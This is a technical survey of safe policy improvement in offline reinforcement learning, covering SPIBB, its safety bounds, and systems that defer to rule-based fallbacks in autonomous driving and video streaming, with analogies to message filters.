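1. For every action with N(s, a) below N_min, copy the baseline's probability of taking it.
2. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest estimated value.

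The estimated value of an action is the total reward expected to follow it, under a model built from the frequencies in the log. If an action led to a certain state in three of its four recorded tries, the model gives that outcome a probability of 75%. These values depend on what the policy does later, so the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and recomputing the values until the policy stops changing.

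Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed version, in which the baseline's probability is only an upper limit for a rare action. The new policy may take such an action less often than the baseline did, but never more often. Take a state with four actions and N_min = 10:

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
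| B | 40 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 25 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A and C are below the threshold, so the strict version leaves them at 0.1 and 0.3. It gives the remaining 0.6 to D, which has a higher value than B. The relaxed version first gives C, the most promising action, as much as the limit allows, which is 0.3. The rest goes to D, the next best, which has enough data to have no limit. A loses its share because it looks bad, even though that judgement is based on only three visits.

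An ordinary learner would choose C every time and earn 4 on average by the model's estimates, but the estimate for C is based on two visits. By the same estimates, the baseline would earn 2.7, strict SPIBB 3.1 and the relaxed version 3.3.

SPIBB thus defers on single actions, whereas the earlier deferral rule for the message filter defers on the whole input. When applied to the filter, SPIBB reduces to that rule, because each labelled message counts towards both "allow" and "block".

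SPIBB usually cannot improve on a baseline of written rules when the log contains only the rules' decisions. Rules usually give the same action every time in a given state, so all other actions have a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero. SPIBB copies those zeros, which makes the new policy identical to the rules however long the log grows. The method can learn something only if the log also includes other actions, from deliberate trials or another source of decisions. A message archive with independent labels avoids the problem.

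### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strict version's performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N_min) × ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) ) − G

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest total reward a policy can collect. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. G is the log-based model's predicted improvement over the baseline.

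The proof works because SPIBB changes an action's probability only where the log has at least N_min examples of that action, so the recorded frequencies are probably close to the true ones. SPIBB's policy and the baseline give the rare actions the same probabilities, so the proof can treat those actions as part of the environment. The model's estimate of either policy's performance is then off by at most half of the first term in the formula, and its estimate of the difference between them is off by at most the whole term. The proof assumes that the baseline produced the log and that the environment has not changed since.

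Before SPIBB, a guarantee of this kind required enough examples of every action in every state:

N(s, a) ≥ 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)

Suppose a small problem has 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum total reward of 1, with a tolerated loss ζ of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05. The first factor is 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so each of the 100 state-action pairs needs about 8.2 million visits, far more than any realistic log would contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) notes that even on very small tasks the least-visited pair almost always has a count of zero.

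SPIBB removes the requirement that every pair reach the threshold, but it does not lower the threshold. The constant in its theorem is four times as large, and if the predicted improvement G is left out, the same tolerance requires an N_min of about 32.8 million.

The experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20. With N_min = 10, the first term of the formula is about 181, in a problem where every policy scores between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these thresholds. It explains why copying the baseline on rare actions is sensible, but only experiments can justify a threshold of 10.

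Much of the 8.2 million comes from having to plan ahead. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to looking about 20 steps into the future, and the formula squares this number, which multiplies the requirement by 400. The term 2^S, which covers uncertainty about the next state, accounts for 17.3 of the logarithm's 25.6. A message filter judges one message at a time, so it has no future steps to plan for and no next state to be uncertain about.

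For single decisions, a result in *Knows What It Knows* is a better guide. To estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to within ε, a learner needs

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

observations. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185. If the estimates for 100 different kinds of message all have to be right at once, each gets a hundredth of the failure probability, and the number rises to 415 per kind. This application to filters is an inference, since Li, Littman and Walsh were writing about coin flips. It also assumes that messages fall into fixed kinds, each with a stable share of spam, and fraudsters have every reason to upset that. Still, it suggests that a count threshold for a filter could have a real statistical basis with hundreds of labelled examples per kind, where a planning problem needs millions.

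### Ordinary learning and rare actions in a gridworld

The first test was a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible score was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a log, trained each method on it and measured the resulting policy's performance. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, because a method that usually helps may occasionally do great damage.

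Ordinary learning from the log beat the baseline on average but stayed well short of the optimum. In its worst 1% of runs it did very badly, sometimes even with large logs. The relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs, and its average was among the best of all the methods. The strict version did slightly worse, and it fell below the baseline only when the threshold was low and the logs were the smallest, with ten trajectories (complete journeys through the grid).

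Laroche and colleagues attribute the failures of ordinary learning to actions that the baseline hardly ever takes. Even a large log may contain only one or two examples of such an action, which can mislead when outcomes are random. For example, a move directly away from the goal has a 5% chance of carrying the agent towards it. If the log contains one try and that try was lucky, the model records a success rate of 100%. With 20 such actions, each tried once, there is a 64% chance that at least one was lucky, and a learner that searches for the highest value will pick it. Graham's minimum count for words guarded against the same kind of error.

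A larger log does not quickly solve the problem. The ordinary learner in these tests assumed the worst about actions with no data, so it avoided them. As the log grows, some of those actions get their first example, and a few of these examples turn out well by chance, which may be why ordinary learning did not improve steadily with more data. The irregularity went away when Laroche and colleagues collected the log with a policy that chose all four actions equally often, and ordinary learning then became safe at 100 trajectories. Both versions of SPIBB still did clearly better, although they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 trajectories or fewer.

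The second experiment also shows why the relaxed version did so well in the first. A reasonable baseline takes good actions more often than bad ones, so an action that is rare in its log is probably a poor one, and dropping it usually helps even when there is little data on it. In the random log, an action's rarity did not indicate its quality, and the strict version did slightly better. The theorem covers only the strict version.

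Two other methods avoided unfamiliar actions without copying a baseline. One planned for the worst environment consistent with the log, and its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. The other subtracted a penalty of κ/√N from the reward, which is the usual exploration bonus with its sign reversed. With κ at 0.003, its average performance was excellent, but some runs on small logs were catastrophic. At 0.004 or above, its policy avoided unfamiliar actions too much to approach the goal, and at 0.002 or below, it behaved much like ordinary learning. SPIBB was less sensitive to its threshold, because setting it too high just returns the baseline.

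### Weak and strong baselines

Returning the baseline is a good outcome only if the baseline is good. Laroche and colleagues examined this on randomly generated problems, with baselines ranging from 10% to 90% of the way between random choice and the best policy.

With the weakest baseline, almost any learning was an improvement. Ordinary learning and the penalty method had the best averages and were safe. SPIBB was too conservative on small logs, where it kept copying a policy that was barely better than chance, and caught up only as the logs grew. With the strongest baseline, the averages were fairly close, but in the worst 1% of runs every method except SPIBB fell below the safety standard. SPIBB itself became slightly unsafe when the threshold was too low.

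A content filter that falls back on a short blocklist is probably closer to the first case, because a guarantee of performing about as well as the blocklist's default is worth little. A payment system with carefully tested rules might be closer to the second.

### A helicopter task with approximate counts

States repeat in the grid, so the program can count them exactly. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on a problem where states do not repeat, a simulated helicopter with a continuous position and velocity and nine possible thrusts. The helicopter had to land close to a target without going too fast. The baseline was a partly trained neural policy.

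They weighted log entries by similarity instead of using any of the pseudo-count methods from game exploration. The count for a state and action adds up the similarity of every log entry with the same action, where similarity is 1 minus the distance between the two states, or 0 if the distance is more than 1. Eight identical entries give a count of 8, and so do 80 entries at a distance of 0.9. The helicopter's whole flying area is only 1 unit wide, so fairly distant log entries add to the count.

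With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps and 300 runs, a standard deep learning method did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. With SPIBB's rule added, the same method beat the baseline's average from N_min = 1, and its worst 10% of runs beat the baseline from N_min = 8. In a preliminary test on a single log, the standard method produced very different policies when only the random numbers used in training changed, while with SPIBB the results were stable from N_min = 4.

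This is good evidence that rough counts can support a useful threshold for a neural policy. The theorem does not cover neural policies, because the proof assumes finitely many states and exact counts. Laroche and colleagues also say they chose a task where distance between states makes sense. Two helicopters at nearly the same place and speed behave similarly, but two invoices that differ in one account number may need different handling.

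SPIBB's benefit also depended on how random the environment was. When there was less noise in the helicopter's movements, the baseline flew better and SPIBB improved on it less. At high noise levels, SPIBB still improved on the baseline, although landing near the target became harder for every policy.

### A gradual threshold

With N_min = 10, an action with 9 visits must keep its old probability, while one with 10 visits can take over the state. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this jump with a budget. Each action has an error e(s, a), which shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and the new policy must satisfy

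Σ e(s, a) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε

in every state, where the sum runs over the actions. Here ε is the size of the budget.

If e is exactly 1/√N for the four actions in the table, moving 0.1 of probability from B (40 visits) to D (25 visits) uses 0.1 × (0.158 + 0.2), or about 0.036, of the budget. Moving the same amount from A (3 visits) to C (2 visits) uses about 0.128. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows a shift of 0.28 from B to D, but only 0.08 from A to C. The policy can still move a little probability to a promising rare action, which strict SPIBB never allows.

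In tests on a gridworld and a navigation task, Soft-SPIBB performed better on average than SPIBB and was also safer. Its theory is weaker, because one of its theorems covers only policies that pass an extra, very conservative test, and the more general one relies on an assumption about how errors spread from state to state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) report in *More for Less* that this assumption rarely holds.

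A message filter has only two actions, so a soft threshold would mean blocking some kinds of message at random, with a probability between the classifier's answer and the rules' answer. That may be hard to defend to the people whose mail it blocks. A ranking system or a queue for human review could use a soft threshold more easily.

### A baseline estimated from the log

Sometimes the baseline is not available as a program, for instance when doctors or other people made the recorded decisions. Simão and colleagues showed that SPIBB can use an estimate from the log instead. If the log has 50 visits to a state and 20 of them took a certain action, the estimated baseline takes that action with probability 0.4. They proved that the guarantee still holds with an additional loss, which shrinks as the number of recorded trajectories grows. For the 25-state problem, with maximum reward 1 and a further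 0.05 probability of failure allowed in each of two places where the estimate can fail, keeping this additional loss to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories. In experiments, SPIBB performed almost as well with the estimate as with the true baseline.

An estimated baseline is a poor fallback for completely new inputs. Simão and colleagues' estimate gives every action the same probability in a state that the log never contains. A filter that imitated its human moderators this way would allow or block an unprecedented message with equal probability. Written rules, by contrast, give a considered default even for inputs that nobody has seen.

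### Tighter bounds and larger problems

Later work has reduced the number of visits that the theorem demands. Wienhöft and colleagues rewrote each action with many possible results as a chain of steps with two possible results each. The rewriting takes place only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same, but the 2^S disappears from the formula:

N_min = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(8·S²·A² / δ)

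For the 25-state problem, the requirement falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million. The saving is greater in larger problems because the old requirement grew in proportion to the number of states, while the new one grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 states, the requirement would be about 28 million instead of 900 million. A second method, based on the exact distribution of two-way outcomes, lowers the figure further. Wienhöft and colleagues still call the counts infeasible and treat N_min as a setting to tune. With thresholds chosen to give the same guarantee as SPIBB's, their best version began to improve on the gridworld baseline with about half as much data.

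Another approach is to pool counts. On an icy grid, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square, so a slip in one is evidence about all of them. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, add the counts of all state-action pairs known to share probabilities. In a gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100.

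Pooling also spreads mistakes, because an estimate that is wrong by chance is wrong in every case that shares it. In some tests, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than they did with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced this effect. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within the theorem's tolerance, but at the lower threshold that tolerance was about 41 points in a 20-round game. Pooling the counts of all messages written from one template in a filter carries a similar risk, and there we don't know in advance that the pooled cases are alike.

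When there are too many situations to count visits to each, *Deep SPI* (2025) derives a bound from the errors of a world model, a learned simulation that predicts rewards and next states. The tolerated loss grows with these errors, so an improvement can be guaranteed without visit counts if the model is accurate. But the bound averages the errors over the situations that the baseline encounters. This average can show that a new policy is acceptable overall, but it doesn't identify which individual inputs are unfamiliar, which deferral also requires.

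None of these bounds shows that the baseline itself is safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make this criticism of SPIBB and add a shield that restricts which actions the policy may choose. From the log they compute a range for each transition probability. If each range has at most a 0.001 chance of missing the true probability, it extends about 0.62 to either side of the estimate after 10 visits and 0.06 after 1,000. The shield permits only actions that, even under the worst values in these ranges, leave a high enough chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. On most of the four benchmarks, shielded SPIBB had better average and worst-case results than plain SPIBB, especially with little data. The designer has to know in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.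 For an allow-or-block filter, knowing which states are unsafe would come close to knowing the correct labels.

The work closest to such a filter is *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which deals with single yes-or-no decisions. Its learner may answer yes or no or abstain, and the baseline decides when it abstains. The method then uses separate data to compute a cautious lower estimate of the combined policy's improvement over the baseline, and adopts the policy only if the evidence is strong enough. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. The method tests the learned model and the fallback together and needs no minimum count for each kind of input. Its assurance applies only to inputs from the same population as the test data, so it would not cover a kind of fraud that first appeared after deployment.

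## A left turn across traffic: training counts and a rule-based planner

Most baselines in the tests of safe policy improvement acted partly at random, but Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) used a planner with hand-written rules in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their system, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning, lets a learned policy drive only when the policy has had enough training on the action it chooses and ten neural networks mostly agree that this action is better than the planner's.

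They tested it at a simulated T-junction without traffic lights. The car has to turn left across traffic from both directions, and the other drivers respond to it in randomly varied ways. An attempt ends when the car gets through, hits something or stands still for about five seconds.

### Eight possible actions

Ten times a second, the rule-based planner generates seven candidate paths for the next six seconds, with different final speeds and sideways positions. It predicts where the other vehicles will be, for instance by assuming that they continue in a straight line at a steady speed, and discards every path that would lead to a collision. It then picks the remaining path with the lowest penalty, a weighted sum that increases with jerky, slow or off-route driving. If no path is left, it brakes. Assuming a steady speed rules out a driver slowing down to let the car in, so the planner may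 wait when it could have gone.

The learned policy chooses among the same seven paths and the brake, so it is a classifier with eight labels. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for getting through the junction and 0 for colliding or getting stuck. Each network estimates the value of an action, which with these rewards is roughly the probability that the car will get through.

The estimates assume that the planner makes every decision after the current one. Zhou and colleagues chose this to make training more stable. It also means that, if the estimates were exact, a policy that departed from the rules only for actions of equal or higher value would do at least as well overall as the rules, by a standard result in reinforcement learning. The estimates are not exact, so the system needs a way to determine when they are reliable.

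The ten networks have the same design but start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random selection of about 80% of the recorded experience. Their estimates should converge where there is plenty of data, but they disagree where there is little, because the estimates there still reflect the different starting weights and data selections.

### Three checks before the learned policy acts

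The learned policy proposes the action that the most networks rate above the planner's. The car takes it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The average of the ten estimates is at least as high for the proposed action as for the planner's action.
2. The share of networks that rate the proposed action higher is greater than a threshold p.
3. In similar states, the networks have trained at least n times on the proposed action and at least n times on the planner's.

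Otherwise the car does what the planner says.

The average and the vote catch different problems. Suppose nine networks give going a value of 0.60 and braking 0.62, while the tenth gives going 0.95 and braking 0.60. Going has the higher average, 0.635 against 0.618, but only because of the tenth network. Since only that network rates going above braking, going fails the vote at any threshold of 0.1 or more. If six networks rate going slightly above braking and four rate it far below, going can win the vote but have the lower average.

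The count guards against accidental agreement, since networks with the same design and overlapping data can all make the same mistake, especially in a state that none of them has trained on. The check covers both actions because the comparison depends on both estimates. In each state, the training program first repeats the planner's action until its count exceeds n and the networks roughly agree on its value, and then tries the alternatives.

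### Bins and repeated updates

Positions and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so the program divides the range of each number into ten equal bins and counts within them. If speeds run from 0 to 30 km/h, each bin is 3 km/h wide, so 13 and 14 km/h share a bin but 14.9 and 15.1 km/h do not.

A state includes the position, speed and heading of the car and of each vehicle around it, which takes four numbers per vehicle. With three other vehicles, there are 16 numbers. Dividing each into ten bins gives 10^16 combinations, compared with about 300,000 frames of recorded driving. Real traffic produces only a tiny fraction of those combinations, but an ordinary scene can still easily have a count of zero. Each further vehicle multiplies the number of combinations by 10,000. A message filter that binned dozens of features this way would have the same problem.

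The count also measures training updates rather than distinct examples, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a single recorded example may be used many times. Their networks train on batches of 64 frames. If the program trains on one batch for every new frame, as the published algorithm suggests, it uses each frame about 64 times on average, so a count of 80 could come from one or two frames. The program also replays dangerous moments more often than others, which raises the count where more independent evidence would be most useful.

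A high number of updates can come from a small amount of data, as with the 20 labelled Icelandic messages that went through training five times. The number still helps show whether the networks have trained long enough to fit their data.

### Success rates and thresholds

Zhou and colleagues saved the policy at many stages of training and tested each version over 1,000 attempts. With deferral, the success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training, and the system beat the planner at every stage. Without deferral, the policy did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps and levelled off after about 200,000.

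With 1,000 attempts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points at 67.2% and 1.4 points at 94.8%, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. The starting rate of 67.2% is probably close to the rule-based planner's own success rate, because a barely trained policy rarely passes the checks. If so, the planner fails on about one attempt in three when used as the fallback.

Zhou and colleagues call the planner's performance a guaranteed lower bound, but they support this with simulation results and give no theorem like the one for SPIBB. The policy also trained and drove at the same junction, so states were unfamiliar because training had not reached them yet. A filter, by contrast, may face messages from a source that did not exist when its archive was collected.

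They varied p on the fully trained system. Above 0.4, higher values made the car use the learned policy less and succeed less often. At p = 1 the rule-based planner made every decision, because no share of votes can exceed 100%. Below 0.4 the setting had little effect, probably because the other checks usually determined whether the car used the learned policy.

The count threshold n worked best in a middle range. Setting n to zero turns the check off, which may let some unreliable decisions through. Adding the check improved the success rate, which suggests that it caught errors the ensemble missed. When n was above about 80, performance could fall again, probably because the planner took over decisions that the learned policy would have made well. The figure of 80 depends on the bins, the batch size and the length of training, so it doesn't show how many examples another system needs.

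### One braking manoeuvre and three test cases

In one recorded turn, the learned policy starts out in control, and the variance among the ten estimates is 0.0073. After 0.2 seconds it selects "keep going", which has a training count of zero in that state, and the variance has risen to 0.028. The system switches to the planner, which brakes the car almost to a stop. If the car had followed the learned policy, it would have accelerated to more than 5 metres per second and might have hit a vehicle turning left in front of it. From 0.6 seconds the learned policy passes the checks again and completes the turn.

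Here deferral did what it is supposed to do, and it took less than half a second of cautious driving. But Zhou and colleagues also examined three situations in which they could compare the networks' estimates with the truth. They took them from the last moment of an attempt, when the true value is simply the final reward:

| Situation | Training count | Variance among networks | Estimates compared with the true value |
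|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 431 | 0.005 | Close, with little scatter |
| Case 2 | 38 | 0.013 | Close, with more scatter |
| Case 3 | 0 | 0.017 | Close, with the most scatter |

The disagreement among the networks increased as the count fell, as it should. But their estimates were about right even in case 3, where they had no training. A threshold of 80 would have given cases 2 and 3 to the planner, although the networks were not badly wrong about either. A low count is therefore a reason to doubt an estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Three selected cases can't show how often the networks do well despite a low count, and the last moment of an attempt is probably easier to judge than the moments before it.

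A much larger test supports the same conclusion. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) measured uncertainty by running a driving network repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. It then sorted 113,000 simulated drives into tenths by this measure. The failure rate was 1.01% in the most certain tenth and 14.96% in the least certain. The measure was very informative, but if a system had handed over every drive in the least certain tenth, about 85% of those handovers would have been false alarms.

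Some learned planners also perform well outside their usual states. *Shift & Drift* (2026) added noise to the controls of simulated cars, which pushed them off their normal paths. A planner trained by reinforcement learning lost at most 8% of its performance, even with strong noise.

The link between disagreement and a shortage of data seems sounder. *SEVI* (2026) tested it for a robot controller by training an uncertainty estimator on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from one region of states and actions, and evaluating it on the same 50 held-out recordings each time. Uncertainty fell steadily as the training data grew. Such measures can therefore detect a shortage of data, but that doesn't establish whether the model is wrong there.

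### When braking is the wrong answer

The planner brakes as a last resort, but braking can also fail at this junction. A car that stops for too long counts as stuck, which lowers the success rate as much as a crash does. This scoring prevents a system from doing well by never moving. However, the success rate doesn't separate crashes from long waits, a difference that matters on a real road. The 5.2% failure rate at the end of training could come mostly from collisions or mostly from cars that waited too long.

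*Centaur* (2025) shows how a cautious fallback can cancel the benefit of a good detector. It tested several uncertainty measures as triggers for a fallback on a learned driving system. The fallback noticeably lowered the overall driving score with every measure, because its paths were too conservative. The measure that best identified likely failures also triggered the fallback most often, so the car scored lower with it than with a less accurate measure. A filter that quarantined every unfamiliar message would have a similar problem, because better detection would put more mail in quarantine.

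Other rule-based planners are much stronger. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 92.12 in a simulation where other vehicles react to the car, while Diffusion Planner, one of several learned planners in the comparison, scored 82.38. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula very similar to the benchmark's scoring formula, and that it receives the exact positions of other vehicles. A fallback may not have these advantages elsewhere. On a second benchmark in *Mosaic*, PDM-Closed scored only 41.23 and Diffusion Planner 24.71, so the rules still did better but were much less dependable than on the first.

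*Mosaic* checks the paths from a learned planner and from PDM-Closed, and orders an emergency stop if both fail. The stop doesn't have to pass the check, because no other option remains. Its designers also raised the braking deceleration from 4.05 to 8 metres per second squared, because the lower value was a limit for passenger comfort.

### Earlier and later confidence-aware systems

Zhou and colleagues built on several years of work on when to trust a learned driver. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) had already used disagreement within an ensemble to decide whether confidence in a driving agent was high enough to let it act. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learned policy take over only when confidence in it is high and the rule-based policy also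 seems to be performing poorly. They calculate confidence from the recorded training data with the central limit theorem, so it depends on the same 1/√N term as an exploration bonus. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either policy alone.

Their condition reverses the usual default, because the rule-based planner drives unless there is a reason to replace it. *SAH-Drive* (2025) also switches between a rule-based and a learned planner, based partly on the planned paths' scores. In an ordinary traffic scene, its learned planner was active only 6.7% of the time. A filter built this way would apply its rules to the messages they clearly cover and use the classifier for the rest. That would suit a blocklist better than using it to judge messages it has no information about.

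The same research group also tested the approach on a real car. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report that their system matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage of learning, in simulations and on an experimental car. They also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, which shows that the method can run outside a simulator but gives little evidence about rare failures. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, the team's leader, Yang Diange, said that large-scale testing on open roads was still to come.

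Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, criticise this line of work because a rule-based floor does not stop an update from making the learned policy worse. They keep the floor and add a test: a new version replaces the old one only if a cautious estimate of its performance, calculated from recorded drives, is higher than the old version's. This test compares whole policies, so the system must still decide separately which planner to use in each state. Driving efficiency was 30.7% higher than with their rule-based planner.

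In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the rules with a policy that learns from human interventions. A second policy learns from rewards and takes over only when it is more than 85% likely to do better. For each policy, a network predicts an average return and a spread around it. If the average is 10 for the second policy and 8 for the human-guided one, and both spreads are 1, the second policy is 92% likely to do better, so it drives. If both spreads are 2, the probability falls to 76% and the human-guided policy stays in control.

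When reward-based learning began, performance dropped by 20% with this rule and by 50% when the system compared only the averages. The system with this rule eventually succeeded in 91% of simulated test drives, compared with 83% for the human-guided policy alone. The researchers also trained and tested it on campus roads. But a network that predicts the spread of returns mainly learns how random the outcomes are. It will not necessarily predict a wide spread in a state that was missing from its training, so this rule lacks the protection that Zhou and colleagues get from a minimum count.

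Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used a rule-based driver mainly to advise a learned policy during training. The policy follows this advice when its uncertainty is high compared with recent values. In fairly dense simulated traffic, success rose from 67% without advice to 74% when advice was available for half of the training. When it was available for three quarters, success fell to 64% because the policy came to rely on it. Advice for one step at a time brought almost no gain, and the best result came from alternating five steps of advice with a five-step break.

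A simple guard added after training stopped the car whenever uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of validation-set values. Success reached 76%, but results varied by about 5 points between runs, so the extra gain may be noise. The guard responds to how unpredictable an action's outcome is, so it could stop the car at a blind corner that the policy has encountered thousands of times, and it might not react to an unfamiliar scene whose outcome looks certain.

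Other recent work relies less on a hard switch. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses an ensemble's uncertainty to adjust a safety constraint, which then corrects the learned action. *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to make regions less unfamiliar to a single shared policy. It summarises how people drive in each region, stores the summary in the car's map, and gives it to the policy when the car arrives. The method still aims to do no worse than a baseline in any region, but its baseline is a learned policy without the regional information. It needs recorded traffic from a region before it can help there.

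## Video streaming: a novelty detector that hands over to a buffer rule

Video streaming has a more dependable fallback than the rule-based planner at the junction, because a simple rule chooses video quality about as well as a well-known learned system on real internet connections. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested three ways of deciding when the learned system should hand control to the rule.

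### Choosing a bitrate for each chunk

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a larger file. The player downloads chunks into a buffer and plays them from there. If the buffer runs empty, the video stalls. Before each download, the player must choose a bitrate without knowing how fast the connection will be.

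Researchers commonly score a session by its quality of experience, or QoE:

QoE = Σ bitrate − μ × Σ stalling time − Σ |change in bitrate between chunks|

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) set μ to 4.3 in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, with bitrates in megabits per second (Mbps). Their highest bitrate was also 4.3 Mbps, so one second of stalling cancelled out one chunk at that bitrate.

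Mao and colleagues used this score as the reward for training Pensieve, a neural policy. Its inputs are the speeds and durations of the last eight downloads, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the buffer level, the previous bitrate and the number of chunks left. It outputs a probability for each of six bitrates. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward still to come. They reported that Pensieve's average QoE was 12% to 25% higher than that of the best existing methods, and that it also did well on kinds of network absent from its training.

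The fallback in Rotman and colleagues' experiment, Buffer-Based, sets the bitrate using only the amount of video in the buffer, not download speeds. It is designed to keep at least 5 seconds of video in reserve. The bitrate rises as the buffer fills and is set to the highest available when the buffer holds more than 15 seconds.

In *A Buffer-Based Approach to Rate Adaptation*, Huang, Johari and colleagues (2014) explain why such a rule works. If the connection can carry at least the lowest bitrate, requesting that bitrate whenever the buffer is nearly empty lets the buffer refill before it runs out. They describe a Netflix session in which the connection dropped from 5 Mbps to 0.35 Mbps. The player overestimated the speed, kept requesting video at 3 Mbps, and froze for 200 seconds, although the lowest bitrate of 0.235 Mbps would have kept the video playing. In two tests with more than half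 a million Netflix users each, buffer-based methods reduced the rate of stalls by 10% to 20%. These methods are weakest in the first few minutes, when the buffer is still filling and its level reveals little about the connection.

Buffer-Based doesn't forecast how the connection will behave, so an unfamiliar network can't mislead it the way it can mislead Pensieve. A blocklist lacks this advantage because it works from the same unfamiliar message as the classifier.

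A randomised trial with real viewers confirmed that the buffer rule performs well. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) found that Pensieve's streams stalled slightly less than Buffer-Based's (0.17% of the time against 0.19%), but Buffer-Based had better picture quality, and they concluded that Pensieve did not outperform it. Fugu, which combined a classical controller with a predictor trained on the service's own traffic, performed best overall. Where such data are available, training on them may work better than deferring to a rule.

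Newer learned systems still have trouble with unfamiliar networks. In *ReForge* (2026), a learned policy did best on all five families of network recordings that resembled the training data, but on only one of four that did not.

### Three signals of an unfamiliar network

Rotman and colleagues built three versions of Pensieve, each with a different signal for handing over to Buffer-Based.

The novelty detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data and returns +1 for points inside it and −1 for points outside. At each step, the system computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds, and the detector classifies a series of these pairs. Another novelty score, such as random network distillation (RND), could replace the support vector machine.

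The policy ensemble, which is applied to the output, consists of five Pensieve policies trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each policy gives a probability for every bitrate, and the system discards the two policies furthest from the average. It then adds up how far the remaining three are from their own average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The sum is 0 if all three give identical probabilities, and about 1 if two of them give 90% to one bitrate and the third gives 90% to another.

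The value ensemble has five critics that estimate the value of the same state under a single Pensieve policy. The system again drops the two furthest from the average and adds up the distances among the other three. Dropping two critics protects against a badly trained one, but it may also remove the only two that react to a new situation.

A policy may still work on a network it has never encountered, which is the argument for examining its output. A novelty detector would hand over to the buffer rule anyway, while a signal based on the policy's decisions could leave the policy in control.

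### Smoothing and switching back

Any connection can be slow for a moment, so none of the three versions acts on a single reading. The novelty detector checks the five latest pairs of mean and standard deviation on recorded mobile data, and the thirty latest on synthetic data, which fluctuate more. Each pair summarizes a window of ten speed measurements, taken one per chunk. Because the windows overlap, five of them cover 14 chunks, or just under a minute of video, and thirty cover 39 chunks, or about two and a half minutes. The system hands over to the buffer rule after three unfamiliar readings in a row.

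Suppose the detector wrongly flagged 5% of readings on a familiar network, independently of one another. The test video has 240 chunks, so a system that acted on single flags would almost certainly hand over by mistake before the end. Requiring three flags in a row would reduce the chance of a mistaken handover to about 3%. In practice this requirement protects less, because successive windows share most of their data, so false flags tend to cluster.

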